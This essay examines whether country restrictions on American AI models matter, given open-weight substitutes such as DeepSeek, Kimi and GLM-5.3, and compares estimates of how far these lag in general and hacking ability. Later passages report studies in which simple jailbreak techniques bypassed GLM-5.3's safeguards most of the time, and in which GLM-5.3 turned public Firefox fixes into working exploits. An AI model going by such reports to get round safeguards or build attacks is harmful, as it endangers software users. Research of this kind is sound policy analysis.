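A large market share can also mean few users. ClickOrlando notes that AI use is low in both Belarus and Cuba. If 8% of Cubans used an AI chatbot, DeepSeek's 49% market share would be about 4% of the population.

It is also unclear from the market shares what DeepSeek's users would otherwise have done. Some may have switched from ChatGPT, while others may never have tried a chatbot before. In Russia, other products held more than half of the market, and these may include Russian models and American ones that people reached by evading the restrictions.

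### Would they have chosen DeepSeek anyway?

Microsoft's researchers wrote that AI adoption is "shaped as much by access and availability as by model quality". This is plausible, but the countries in the table differ from the rest of the world in other ways that favour DeepSeek.

Price is one reason people in blocked countries use DeepSeek. Its chatbot is free and its licence lets anyone use and adapt the model, which matters more in a poor country such as Cuba than in a rich one such as Switzerland. Financial sanctions may also make it difficult to pay an American company from Russia or Iran, even if the company is willing to accept the money. That difficulty would remain if OpenAI added both countries to its list of supported countries.

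In many places, DeepSeek's popularity also tracked whether it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. It grew quickly in parts of Africa, including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda. Microsoft attributes its growth in Africa partly to promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei. People whose phones come with a free chatbot may never try another one, so they may never learn whether they would have been blocked from it.

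China's 89% is the least informative figure because the Chinese government also restricts foreign AI services, so most people there couldn't use OpenAI's service freely even if the company offered it. Western governments, including those of Germany, Australia and the United States, have tried to limit DeepSeek's use for security reasons. Part of the contrast between Belarus and Germany therefore comes from German caution about DeepSeek rather than American restrictions on Belarus.

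DeepSeek's share in Iran doesn't fit the theory that blocking drives people to DeepSeek. The US embargo on Iran is much broader than the sanctions on Belarus, yet DeepSeek's share in Iran was less than half its share in Belarus. Iranians may have more practice at getting around blocks, or Belarusians may own more Chinese phones.

The growth figures are a little more useful, because they cover every AI tool. AI use grew by 24.6% in Russia, compared with 25.6% in Kazakhstan and 25.5% in Kyrgyzstan. This suggests that the restrictions didn't stop AI use from growing about as fast in Russia as in those countries, however Russians got access. But growth rates don't show what share of people use AI, since a rise from 8% to 10% of the population and a rise from 32% to 40% are both increases of 25%. Microsoft's list also contains only the fastest-growing countries, so a restricted country where AI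 use had stagnated wouldn't appear on it.

People also make and use open-weight models in places where access to other models isn't restricted. Amazon, which could buy almost any American model, published an open-weight model called Ergo in December 2026. Companies may prefer such models because they are cheap, can be adapted, or let them keep confidential data on their own systems. A Russian bank has all these reasons too, besides the restrictions, so its choice of an open-weight model doesn't prove that the restrictions caused it.

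A before-and-after comparison like the Italian one would be more convincing, but most of these countries never had official access to ChatGPT or Claude, so there is no period of official access to compare against. The June 2026 suspension created a sudden change, but users kept access to Anthropic's other models. For many, the easiest substitute was therefore another version of Claude, and any increase in DeepSeek use would have reflected only part of the switching.

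The suspension also added to the debate over whether such limits were still worthwhile. Two weeks into it, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discussed a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning people. He agreed, because freely available models had come so close to the frontier.

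### Three months behind, or seven

How much a blocked user gives up by switching depends on how far the substitute lags. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

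Open-weight models trailed closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, scored 160 on an index of hacking ability. Closed models passed that level between March, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157, and April, when GPT-5.5 scored 162.

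Part of the difference comes from what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of only four months in general ability, averaged over the first five months of 2026. Chinese developers may have put more effort into ordinary programming than into hacking, or American developers may have pulled further ahead in hacking.

Epoch AI published its cybersecurity estimate on 16 October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters. If Kimi is better at hacking than GLM-5.3, the gap had narrowed by December.

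The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. When Kimi's parameters came out on 4 November, the gap was 64 days by Raschka's measure, and it reached 93 only because another 29 days passed. A user who doesn't need to hold the parameters could have switched sooner, because Moonshot began selling access through its own API on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1's release.

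Estimates of how far open-weight models lag can differ by months depending on the tests used. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it appeared in July 2024. By SemiAnalysis' average, open-weight models took about seven months to match GPT-4o. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more useful. If Raschka's index relies mainly on public questions, three months is probably too low an estimate of the gap.

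Government testers have reached similar conclusions about hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true, since AI companies improve their models a great deal in half a year.

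| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | general | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | general | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | mixed | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, secret tests | mixed | 8–10 months |

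Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. That would matter for comparing American and Chinese research, but a geographic restriction can only deprive people of models on sale, so public release dates are the right ones for judging it. American developers also say distillation is part of why the gap is narrow. If they are right, access by a few laboratories has made the restrictions less effective against everybody else.

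### What the gap is worth

Suppose a block stops a share *s* of the targeted use, and the best substitute is a fraction *v* as useful as the blocked model. The targeted group then loses *s*(1 − *v*) of the benefit the model would have given it. If the block stops 80% of the use and the substitute is 90% as useful, the group loses 8%. A perfect block would raise the loss only to 10%. If the substitute were half as useful, a block that stops 80% of the use would make the group lose 40%.

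When good substitutes exist, a provider gains little by more strictly enforcing a block meant to hold back a whole economy, but its permitted customers still face all the extra identity checks and mistaken bans. For everyday work like summarising documents or fixing simple code, a model three months behind the frontier is probably at least 90% as useful as a frontier model.

For some tasks, *v* stays near zero until a substitute crosses a threshold. A criminal who wants a model to build a complete cyberattack by itself has no use for one that gets 90% of the way and then fails. A block on closed models keeps this ability from him until an open-weight model can finish the job too. After that, the block denies him almost nothing, however far ahead the best closed model is. The leading closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3, but that lead only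 matters for attacks that GLM-5.3 can't manage.

Substitutes have not ended the demand for relays, and price may be one reason. Moonshot charges $10 for a million tokens of Kimi K3.1 Pro's output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A relay that sells Claude at 14 cents on the dollar would charge $2.80 for the same amount of Opus output. An honest relay is therefore much cheaper than the legal substitute and supplies a slightly better model. But if the relay bills for twice the tokens used and substitutes another model half the time, a million tokens of genuine Opus output cost $11.20, and the customer would have done better to buy Kimi.

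The closest substitute may be another American product, as it was for the Beijing entrepreneur who replaced Claude Code with Codex. As long as companies enforce similar rules with different strictness, a crackdown by one may first send customers to another.

### What providers lose when users leave

When a user moves to a downloaded model, the old provider can no longer watch for misuse, close the account or withdraw the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass open-weight models' safeguards because no one controls access to the models.

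The loss is smaller if people switch to a chatbot hosted by its Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek's, because the developer can still see what users ask and refuse requests. But American companies can no longer see what those users ask, and any revenue goes to a rival, which can spend it on its next model. The users' questions also go to a company that, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government can compel to share data.

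GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a capable substitute with weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's protected Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, although CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

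Geographic restrictions are only partly to blame for this. Z.ai would presumably have published GLM-5.3 whether or not Anthropic served customers in China, and a determined attacker would choose a model without safeguards anyway. Anthropic also could see little about the people who reached Claude through relays. The restrictions therefore reduce oversight only of users who would otherwise have had ordinary accounts, and hardly any of those users are dangerous.

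### What delay can still gain

A restriction that only delays access can be worthwhile if someone uses the delay. Anthropic announced the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. In the meantime, the organisations given access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

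That is a substantial achievement for a few months, though finding a security hole is only the first step in repairing it. But it is not a good argument for country lists, because the delay came from withholding the model from nearly everyone, including most Americans. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to the public in every supported country, a criminal in any of those countries could have bought it, and a relay could have resold it in unsupported ones.

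Defenders also have less time than they used to. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models in hacking ability by six to ten months through most of 2025, and that the gap then narrowed to between four and seven. If a hospital needs six months to update its systems and an open-weight model catches up in four, the hospital will be exposed for the last two. Attackers can now move quickly once a fix becomes public. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.
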